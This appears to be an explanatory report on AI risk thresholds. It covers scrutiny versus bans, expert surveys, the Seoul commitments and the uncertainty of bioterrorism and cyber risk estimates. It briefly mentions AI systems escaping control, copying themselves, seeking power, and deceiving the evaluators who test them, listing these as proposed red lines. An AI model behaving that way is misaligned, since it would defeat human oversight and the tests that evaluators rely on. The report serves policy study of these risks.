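# When an AI model exceeds a risk threshold: further scrutiny before deployment or a strict ban

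## What can crossing a risk threshold require?

A risk threshold is a limit on the acceptable probability and severity of a harm. A company or regulator sets the limit in advance, and analysts later compare it with an estimate of the risk from a particular activity. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such thresholds for decades. The practice is newer in artificial intelligence. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, began publishing safety frameworks with various kinds of thresholds in late 2023. They are concerned with large-scale harms, such as a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon with a model's help or an AI system escaping human control.

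When a model's estimated risk exceeds the threshold, one possible response is further scrutiny, which means extra evaluation or review before deployment (the release of the model to users). The result can permit the release or stop it. Another possible response is a strict ban, which forbids the developer to deploy the model regardless of any other consideration. The UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, gathered experts to discuss thresholds at the AI Action Summit in France in early 2025, and the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* still listed the right response among the open questions. Both responses depend on a risk estimate, and estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are unreliable.

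### What each kind of threshold measures

Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template in which the probability that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X dollars of damage may not increase by more than Y percentage points. To use made-up numbers, a regulator might say that releasing a model must not raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by more than 0.1 percentage points. If analysts estimate that a new model would raise it by 0.3 percentage points, the model has crossed the threshold, regardless of how well it did on any particular test.

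The template limits an increase in risk, so it concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. Measuring that requires choosing a baseline. If five companies each use a baseline that already includes their rivals' models, each can add 0.08 points and stay under the limit, while together they raise the risk by 0.4 points. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, calls this "risk creep". A baseline fixed at some past year avoids this, but it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards.

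A threshold's scope matters as much as its number. American regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the same total. Applying the combined limit to each danger separately would allow three times the total risk. The period a threshold covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues point out that a twelve-month window for AI harms would suit the business calendar but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

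A threshold can also treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same expected toll. Dutch nuclear regulators permit a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N² for an accident that kills 10 × N people. So they tolerate a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for a hundred deaths, and 1 in a billion for a thousand deaths. Expected deaths per year (probability times deaths) fall from 0.0001 for the ten-death accident to 0.000001 for the thousand-death accident.

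Few AI thresholds are like this. Most are capability thresholds, which set a level of model ability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, at which stated safeguards become necessary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes them as the most common type, largely because developers can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate a probability of harm. But ability is only a proxy for risk, since whether a model's knowledge of pathogens leads to deaths also depends on, among other things, how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies that set capability thresholds seemed mostly to consider whether large-scale harm was possible and to neglect how likely it was.

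A capability threshold can be numerical without being a risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment, quotes a deployment criterion from the developer xAI that requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. The figure is precise, but it measures how the model behaves on a benchmark, not the probability of an attack or the number of victims.

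Training-compute thresholds, which count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, are an even less direct measure of harm. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its provider to evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ and required developers to notify the government and report the results of adversarial testing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) records that the order was rescinded in January 2025. Compute is easy to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so it is a reasonable first filter for deciding which models to examine. It is a bad basis for deciding which to release, since a small model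 can be dangerous and a large one harmless.

A red line is a capability that people consider unacceptable regardless of safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as unmanageable. In the international debate about AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), developers would have to show that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability before it reaches the market. But usage is loose, and Jackson and colleagues also apply the term to laws in California and New York that call for risk assessment and mitigation rather than prohibition.

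Red lines are hard to draw well. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about them. One participant said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the abstract danger that prompted it. A former researcher at a frontier laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

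Koessler and colleagues propose that developers use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps how a capability could lead to harm. It sets the capability threshold at the level where, without safeguards, the risk would exceed the acceptable limit. On release day, the developer compares test results with that threshold. It has already made a rough estimate of probability, which is harder, at the design stage.

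### From a notice to an outright ban

Koessler and colleagues describe several things that crossing a risk threshold could require. With prohibition added at the far end, they run roughly from mild to severe:

1. Notify someone. The developer tells its board of directors or a regulator, and nothing else has to change.
2. Evaluate further. The developer runs an extra suite of in-depth tests, possibly with outside evaluators.
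3. Add safeguards and estimate again. The developer might train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor for misuse or restrict access, and then repeat the risk estimate.
4. Get permission. The board or the regulator has to agree before the release goes ahead, or at least has the power to veto it.
5. Ban until conditions are met. The model stays off the market until specified safeguards are in place or the risk has come down.
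6. Ban outright. No safeguard opens the way to deployment.

Adding safeguards and estimating the risk again is ordinary practice in risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a loop in which the developer keeps adding mitigations until the risk is acceptable. If that fails, the developer halts deployment or recalls a model already on the market, so even the gentler responses can end in a refusal to deploy.

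Regulators can also combine responses by setting two thresholds. British nuclear regulators call a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many industries apply a rule known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, and may proceed only after showing that it has done so.

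Further scrutiny means little unless a person or body can refuse deployment based on the result. Suppose the rule requires only an in-depth evaluation of the model that would add 0.3 points. The developer can comply in full by running the tests, confirming the 0.3, filing the report and releasing the model on schedule. The form of the power to refuse also matters. An overworked regulator that fails to act lets the model through if it only has a veto, but holds the model back if the developer needs its permission.

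In the Frontier Model Forum's account of company frameworks, a developer applies two thresholds. If a model crosses the first, an "enabling capability threshold", it needs closer assessment and stronger safeguards. The developer then uses the second to decide whether the model, with those safeguards, is fit to deploy. This decision draws on capability tests, the expected strength of the safeguards and the resilience of society, so the developer keeps a good deal of discretion.

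### Thresholds that inform and thresholds that determine

An inaccurate risk estimate can make a safe model look too dangerous (a false positive) or a dangerous model look safe enough (a false negative). A badly placed threshold can cause either error even when the estimate is accurate.

A regulator who worries more about false negatives than false positives can require a safety margin, a gap between the threshold and the highest estimate that will pass. With a threshold of 0.1 points and a margin of 0.04, only estimates up to 0.06 would pass. More models that are safe would then fail. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a margin to cover weak testing, later gains in capability and users getting around safeguards. They also find that company frameworks often omit such a margin.

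Koessler and colleagues distinguish between letting a risk threshold determine a decision and letting it inform one. A threshold determines the decision when it is the sole basis for it, so a developer with a risk estimate of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.1 does not deploy. It informs the decision when the people in charge also weigh other considerations, such as capability tests, the benefits of the model or the chance that a competitor is about to release something similar. A rule can also combine the two by requiring extra evaluation above the threshold while leaving the release itself to judgement.

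Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions rather than determine them until risk estimates become more reliable. This is a sensible response to poor estimates, but it is in tension with one of their own arguments for thresholds. They argue that a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to persuade itself later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Much of that benefit is lost if the board may weigh the estimate against a rival's release date. However, a threshold that determines the decision gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low estimate.

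### What ends a ban

People use "ban" for rules that have different effects once a developer adds safeguards. For example, the developer of the 0.3-point model might monitor for misuse and restrict access to vetted customers.

Under a strict ban, the developer may not deploy the model while the estimate is above 0.1. The ban is strict because decision-makers must ignore the model's benefits and the drawbacks of delay, but it need not be permanent. If analysts repeat the estimate with the new safeguards included and get 0.08, the developer may deploy the model.

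A conditional ban specifies what would lift it. If the conditions are monitoring and vetted access, the developer may deploy once both are working, even if a new estimate would put the risk at 0.2. Regulators might prefer this version because they distrust the estimates, and an inspector can check whether a safeguard exists more easily than whether a probability is right. If the condition is instead that risk must fall below the threshold, the rule works in practice like a strict ban.

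A red line applies regardless of safeguards. If society drew one at the ability to carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack, no amount of monitoring or vetting would allow a developer to deploy a model with that ability. The developer would have to remove the ability or never release the model.

### Both ideas in one text: the Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to voluntary commitments, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Much of the text is about scrutiny. The companies promise to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and to monitor how close each model comes to them.

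If a model reaches a threshold, the companies may continue developing or deploying it only if they judge that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

This is stronger than a rule about release, since it covers development too. It is weaker than a red line, because a model becomes acceptable again once safeguards reduce its risk enough. The companies themselves make the assessment that decides whether a model is acceptable. They also choose the metric. They can define thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards in place or the context of deployment, so a signatory can comply without ever stating a probability. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers have since differed in how they use thresholds, with some stopping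 release when a model crosses one and others requiring stronger safeguards.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations at the same summit committed to developing shared risk thresholds, including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds as of January 2026.

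## What do experts think should follow when a threshold is crossed?

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts this question in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. In September and October 2024, they invited 379 people to rate 98 statements about AI thresholds, and 166 took part. They sent 268 of the invitations to the OECD's network of AI experts, who come from government, business, universities and civil society, and the other 111 to AI researchers at leading institutions. Nearly half of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain, and about a fifth worked in the private sector. Most respondents were already close to AI policy, and Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative.

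Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them. About 115 people rated each statement about what should happen after a model exceeds a threshold. The table gives the most relevant mean scores, with the statements shortened.

| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should scrutinise it further before deploying it | 1.49 |
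| If a model crosses a red line, the company should pause development and deployment until it no longer does | 1.27 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| The lack of reliable estimation methods makes it hard to set and evaluate risk thresholds | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| If a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place, it should pause development and deployment | 0.83 |
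| Because risk estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule | 0.00 |

Further scrutiny had the third-highest score of all 98 statements. The only statements respondents agreed with more strongly were that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how they are set (1.54).

But agreeing with further scrutiny commits a respondent to very little. The statement gives model evaluations as an example but does not specify what the company should do if they confirm that the risk is too high. Both someone who wants the model banned and someone who expects it to pass can strongly agree. A regulator could also require extra evaluation first, then ban the model if the estimate stays above the threshold. Respondents never had to choose between scrutiny and a ban, so the gap between 1.49 and 0.00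 does not mean that they preferred scrutiny.

### What a score of zero can show

The statement about strict rules is hard to interpret because it combines a conclusion with a reason for it. The conclusion is that exceeding a risk threshold should not lead automatically to a ban, and the reason is that current risk estimates are unreliable. Respondents who disagreed may have thought the estimates were good enough to act on, or they may have thought the estimates were poor and therefore wanted a strict rule as a precaution. Someone who opposed strict bans because of the benefits society would lose could have answered either way, depending on whether they were reacting to the conclusion or the reason.

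The score of 1.23 for the lack of reliable methods suggests that few respondents had much faith in the estimates. If so, most of those who disagreed with the statement probably accepted that estimates are unreliable but did not think this ruled out a strict rule.

Schuett and colleagues write that participants "did not express a strong opinion" on a strict rule, "primarily due to the unreliability of current risk estimation methods". The mean score cannot establish this reason. The unreliability was part of the statement that respondents rated, and the score does not show why they rated it as they did.

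The mean of zero for the strict-rule statement probably reflects divided opinion rather than a lack of opinion. Schuett and colleagues list the five statements with the largest shares of "neither agree nor disagree" answers, the lowest being 21.7%, and the five with the largest shares of "I don't know" answers, the lowest being 8.7%. The strict-rule statement is on neither list, so roughly 70% of respondents or more must have agreed or disagreed with it. For the mean to be zero, the two sides must have balanced.

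However, the statement is also missing from the list of the five most disputed, which Schuett and colleagues rank by standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. The lowest value on that list is 0.903. If 47 of 117 respondents had somewhat agreed, 47 had somewhat disagreed and 23 had done neither, the mean would be zero and the standard deviation about 0.90, just low enough to stay off the list. If even one person on each side had instead answered "strongly", the statement would have made the list. Taken at face value, the figures therefore imply an even split in which almost nobody felt strongly. That would be surprisingly mild for a question like this, and the published figures may instead not be entirely consistent.

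Respondents may also have had different thresholds in mind. The survey defined a threshold in general as a point above which additional mitigations are necessary, which is a much weaker standard than saying deployment is wrong above that point. Respondents rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). They favoured one threshold for unacceptable risk and a lower one for broadly acceptable risk (0.91), with an ALARP rule in between (0.90). Someone who favours this scheme could support a ban above the upper threshold and still reject a strict rule for "a risk threshold" in general, since a model that exceeds only the lower one would need more safeguards but not a ban.

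This may explain why respondents supported (at 1.25) a threshold for unacceptable risk but divided over a strict rule. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether a company may deploy a model whose estimated risk is above the unacceptable level, a question that would settle the matter.

The zero shows that these experts did not agree that poor estimates rule out a strict ban. It does not show whether they wanted or opposed one.

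### Answers to an open question

The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* ran from late July to 1 October 2024. One of its six open questions was what requirements governments should impose on systems that exceed a threshold.

Schuett and colleagues analysed replies from 45 participants. Continuous monitoring with testing was the most common proposal (15 participants), followed by accountability and liability requirements (13), detailed mitigation measures (10) and third-party evaluation through licensing or certification (5). Licensing comes closest to a ban, since a regulator can refuse a licence. Three participants named self-replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself, as a red line.

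The main proposals did not include an outright ban, but this is only weak evidence that participants opposed one. Participants were asked about requirements for systems over the threshold, which invites people to describe conditions rather than a ban. They were also not representative of the public. They included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Lennart Heim, who has written about training-compute thresholds, and both also took the expert survey.

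Thirteen participants discussed risk thresholds as a useful type of threshold, compared with 19 for capability thresholds. One participant objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

### Why stopping rules based on capabilities have more support

The experts were much more willing to stop a company because of what a model can do than because of an estimate of risk. The pauses they supported also went further than a ban on release, since they covered development too. An obvious explanation is that developers find capabilities easier to test. Raman and colleagues note that capability metrics also account for potential impact without the compounding uncertainties of likelihood estimates.

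But the survey suggests that trust in testing is not the whole explanation. Respondents gave 1.21 to the statement that the limitations of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate, and 1.23 to the equivalent statement about risk estimates. So they seem to have been about as worried about the tests as about the estimates, yet they supported pauses that depend on the tests.

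Part of the difference comes from how the statements were written. Anyone who accepts that a capability is a red line has largely agreed already that a company should stop when a model has it. Respondents agreed more strongly that companies should pause at a red line (1.27) than that red lines should exist (1.01). Some apparently had doubts about drawing red lines but thought that companies should respect any that were drawn.

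The pause for capability thresholds applies only if the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place, and it ends once the model no longer exceeds the threshold. This makes it a conditional ban, which a developer can avoid by improving its safeguards. The survey's example of a strict rule was that a system which exceeds a risk threshold "may not be deployed", and it did not mention any way to lift the ban. A developer could still add safeguards and estimate the risk again, but respondents had to infer this.

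Small changes in wording may have moved the scores by about a third of a point. When Schuett and colleagues asked in another part of the survey whether red lines should be used to decide whether to pause development, the score was 0.93 instead of 1.27. The equivalent statement about capability thresholds scored 0.50 instead of 0.83 and was the second most disputed of all 98 statements. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Since the strict-rule statement was worded *against* a strict rule, this tendency would make support for such a rule look lower than it was. The gap between capability rules and risk rules is probably real, but smaller than the scores suggest.

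A better reason to prefer capability rules is that they are easier for outsiders to check. An outside evaluator can repeat a test of whether a model helps novices with a laboratory protocol. A claim that the model raises the yearly probability of an attack by 0.3 percentage points is much harder to check, because it depends on assumptions about attackers, defences and how other companies behave. The respondents rated outside verification highly, so this difference may have mattered to them.

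In practice, though, capability thresholds are often hard to verify as well. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, find that companies' published thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for third parties to tell whether a model has crossed one or to compare requirements between companies. They warn that a lack of common minimum thresholds could lead to a race to the bottom in safety.

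A capability rule also depends on an estimate of probability, made when the rule is designed rather than when it is applied. Respondents gave only moderate support (0.54) to basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Private-sector respondents were slightly against it (−0.08), while everyone else was in favour (0.70). Companies that set capability thresholds without stating the level of risk behind them may be avoiding the argument about risk estimates.

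### The case for letting estimates inform decisions

Koessler and colleagues think companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds, set with the help of risk thresholds, and treat risk thresholds themselves as advisory until risk estimates become more reliable. Risk thresholds could then play a more direct part in decisions. They consider risk thresholds more principled because people ultimately care about the probability and severity of harm, and they add that regulators should ultimately define these thresholds.

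Under a strict ban, the estimated risk of 0.3 points would be enough to block the model's deployment, even if the analysts who produced the estimate thought it could plausibly be off by a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues would treat the estimate as a warning, and the company could still decide not to deploy.

The main advantage of further scrutiny is that it doesn't rely on a weak risk estimate more than the estimate's accuracy justifies. Under a strict ban, a false positive deprives the public of a useful model, and nobody has the authority to correct the error. But discretion makes it easier for a company to rationalise a release, and the survey respondents were wary of companies' judgement. They gave 1.44 to the statement that companies may downplay risks, intentionally or not, to stay below risk thresholds. This concern applies to both responses, since a company can bias either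 the risk estimate that triggers a ban or the judgement it makes after further scrutiny.

The survey only partly supports the recommendation. Respondents clearly agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22), and more weakly that they should help to set capability thresholds (0.56). They did not agree that unreliable estimates are a reason to keep risk thresholds out of strict rules. That statement closely follows the reasoning of the paper that Jonas Schuett, the survey's lead author, wrote with Koessler. A person can consistently believe that risk thresholds should inform most decisions and determine the extreme ones.

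It is also unclear how long "until estimates improve" would last, since a company that wants to keep its discretion can always say that the estimates are not yet good enough. When experts met at the AI Action Summit in 2025, some participants argued that AI is too new and changes too quickly for thresholds like those in nuclear power and aviation. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This reply has some force, but nuclear engineers could at least study how individual valves and pumps fail.

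### The case for firm limits

Raman and colleagues start from the same uncertainty, but they argue that society should prevent the worst harms before they occur and cannot wait for good data on events that have never happened. They therefore want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They would allow for poor estimates by setting the limit further from the danger, rather than by giving those estimates less weight in the decision, as Koessler and colleagues propose.

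They suggest setting the limit where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes "severe". If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards. They also argue that users can get around most safeguards or remove them with further training, so some thresholds should apply regardless of safeguards, as a red line would.

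They accept, for example, that it might be tolerable for a model to give novices information about biological and chemical weapons if the novices had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. But this argument requires a reliable estimate of that chance, and without one they set the threshold conservatively. In areas such as healthcare and lending, they would go further and let regulators forbid some uses of AI because the risk estimates are too uncertain, even before the risk reaches a critical level. They therefore treat an unreliable estimate as a reason for a ban, which is the reverse of the reasoning in the survey's strict-rule statement.

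Raman and colleagues also call intolerable risks "absolute" and say that no benefit could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. But almost any model has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so somebody still has to decide how large the chance must be before the risk counts as intolerable. Regulators therefore have to weigh risks against benefits when they set the threshold, even though Raman and colleagues rule out doing so at deployment. For risks below the intolerable level, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing substantial risks against substantial benefits.

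Raman and colleagues say that not every threshold warrants an immediate halt, and that some should lead to stronger risk management instead. They also recommend more testing when a result is too uncertain to show whether a model has crossed the limit. Suppose, hypothetically, that a regulator will not accept a model that raises novices' success rate at a dangerous task by 20 percentage points or more. A trial finds an increase of 15 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 22. Because the interval extends above the limit, Raman and colleagues would have the developer repeat the trial with more participants. If the interval then narrows to between 11 and 19, the model is below the limit.

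Raman and colleagues disagree with Koessler and colleagues mostly about what should happen if doubt remains after further scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues would leave the decision to the judgement of the people in charge. Raman and colleagues would hold the developer to a limit that already allows for the doubt, and they would not let the developer set that limit alone.

A few months later, the same researchers argued more bluntly in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) that safeguards are often too weak to rely on alone, and that a company's plan for a model near an intolerable threshold has to include refusing to release it. They wanted governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, and compared AI with food and medicine, where manufacturers do not have the final say on whether their products are safe.

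Raman and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, in which almost 97% of experts thought it technically feasible to trigger an immediate halt when a frontier model breaches an intolerable-risk threshold. Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Experts who think a halt is feasible may not think it is wise, so the 97% figure is not directly comparable with the zero in Schuett and colleagues' survey.

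### What scientists' red lines ask for

Some scientists have proposed limits that do not mention probability at all. Schuett and colleagues reproduce a statement from March 2024 by Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, in Beijing. It proposes five red lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
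- No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other lines.

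These lines differ in strictness. The line on cyberattacks fits the definition of a red line used here, because it rules out an ability regardless of safeguards. The line on power-seeking concerns what a system does, so a developer might learn only after deployment that a model has crossed it. The line on copying and self-improvement has an exception for human approval, so it is closer to a conditional ban.

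The line on deception would make the others easier to enforce, since developers and regulators can rely on tests only if the model is not misleading them. It is also the hardest to check, because a deceptive model could mislead the people testing it for deception.

The proposals avoid some of the problems with risk estimates, because nobody has to predict how many people will attempt an attack. But evaluators would still have to judge what counts as a "substantial" increase in the ability to design weapons, or how large a financial loss has to be before it is "serious". Two competent evaluators could run the same tests and disagree about whether a model had crossed the line. Raman and colleagues suggest treating self-replication as a red line but setting the threshold several levels below it, so that a developer has to act before anyone needs to settle whether a model has reached the red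 line.

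## How unreliable are estimates of catastrophic risk from AI?

Analysts estimate the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic by breaking an attack into steps, estimating each step from whatever evidence they can find, and multiplying the estimates. They cannot rely on counting past cases because bioterrorism has been very rare and there is little data on incidents involving AI. The evidence has improved since 2024, but the results can still easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

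### Building an estimate for one scenario

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers a scenario in which a "lone wolf" engineers a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. A lone wolf here is one person, or a group of up to five, who takes no orders from a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI systems can coach people through the laboratory work and help them plan the attack. He makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else who might try. The table gives his main figures for people with these bachelor's degrees.

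| Step | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| Chance that one of them tries in a given year | 0.03 in a million | 0.06 in a million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

On these figures, 200,000 people in the group could make a virus at baseline and 2.2 million could with AI help. Multiplying these numbers by each person's chance of trying gives 0.006 capable attempts a year at baseline and 0.13 with AI help, a 22-fold increase. Righetti also accounts for attackers the authorities would catch or stop.

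Across all three groups, he estimates that AI help would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. (These are medians from a simulation, so they do not exactly equal the product of the figures in the table.) The overall increase is only about sevenfold because people with doctorates account for much of the baseline risk, and coaching helps them less.

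Some of these inputs are much better founded than others. Researchers can test whether a model helps graduates with laboratory work, but no experiment can show whether AI help would double the share of graduates who attempt mass murder. That doubling is purely a judgement, and without it the 22-fold increase would be 11-fold.

Righetti's figures also leave out safeguards, which can determine whether a model stays under a risk limit. Suppose a regulator applied the earlier hypothetical limit of 0.1 percentage points to this risk. The increase in Righetti's figures is about 0.9 points. If safeguards kept 90% of would-be attackers from getting help, the increase would fall to about 0.09 points and the model would pass. If they stopped only 80%, the increase would be about 0.18 points and the model would fail.

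Few analysts could confidently distinguish an estimate of 80% from one of 90%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that, across 52 models, refusal rates for biology requests that models should decline varied by more than 90 percentage points. Even a high refusal rate does not show how often a determined attacker would get around the refusals.

### How the uncertainty multiplies

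Suppose an estimate is the product of five factors, and analysts are 90% confident that each true value lies between a third of their figure and three times it. If all five figures were too low by a factor of three, the true risk would be 243 times the estimate (3⁵). But errors usually partly cancel. If they are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, in each direction. An estimate of 0.3 points would then have a 90% interval from about 0.03 to 3.5 points, or from about a quarter of the 0.1-point limit to 35 times the limit.

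The least certain factor contributes most to the combined uncertainty. If one of the five is uncertain by a factor of ten instead of three, the combined uncertainty doubles to a factor of about 24. Knowing one of the other factors exactly would reduce this only to about 20. Errors may also be linked. An analyst who overrates a model's ability will probably overstate its effect on several steps at once, and those errors will not cancel.

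Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly probability of an epidemic with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%. His baseline interval runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, so the two overlap considerably.

Wide uncertainty also pushes the mean above the median. In the five-factor example, the mean is about three times the median, because doubling an estimate adds more risk than halving it removes. A model with a median estimate of 0.05 points would be under the 0.1-point limit, but its mean of 0.15 would exceed it. A threshold therefore has to specify which figure it applies to. Anterola and colleagues suggest that triggers could refer to percentiles of the simulated distribution, which would at least make the uncertainty visible.

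### How far apart the experts are

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

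These figures are close to Righetti's, but the agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The two studies define the event differently, and they are not fully independent, because the institute helped run a survey for Righetti's paper.

The median also hides wide disagreement. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey by the institute of 77 people, who again gave a median of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least 200 times as high.

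Estimates can be close and still not settle whether a model exceeds a risk threshold. Righetti estimates 12,000 extra deaths a year and values them at about $100 billion, the level he cites for "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) reviewed his work and gave their own figures. Their medians imply about 6,000 extra deaths, or $50 billion at the same rate. A twofold difference is small in this field, but here it puts the risk below the threshold.

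The risk from cyberattacks ought to be easier to estimate, because experts can draw on decades of incident data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the non-profit SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. The researchers then asked how these factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks on two hacking benchmarks.

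Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study of one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which they made estimates, discussed them and then revised them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

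Expert time was scarce, so Murray and colleagues used an AI model to simulate five cybersecurity experts for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

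A commenter on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling it. Asking directly would avoid multiplying errors across steps, and experts can allow for routes to harm that a risk model omits. But if one expert says 0.005% and another says 1%, a regulator can't tell from those answers why they differ. With a risk model, the regulator can see whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about how much the AI helps, and might be able to test the second.

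### The wet-lab trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested one step of the biological scenario directly. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

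Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance, so this does not mean that the models made people worse. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

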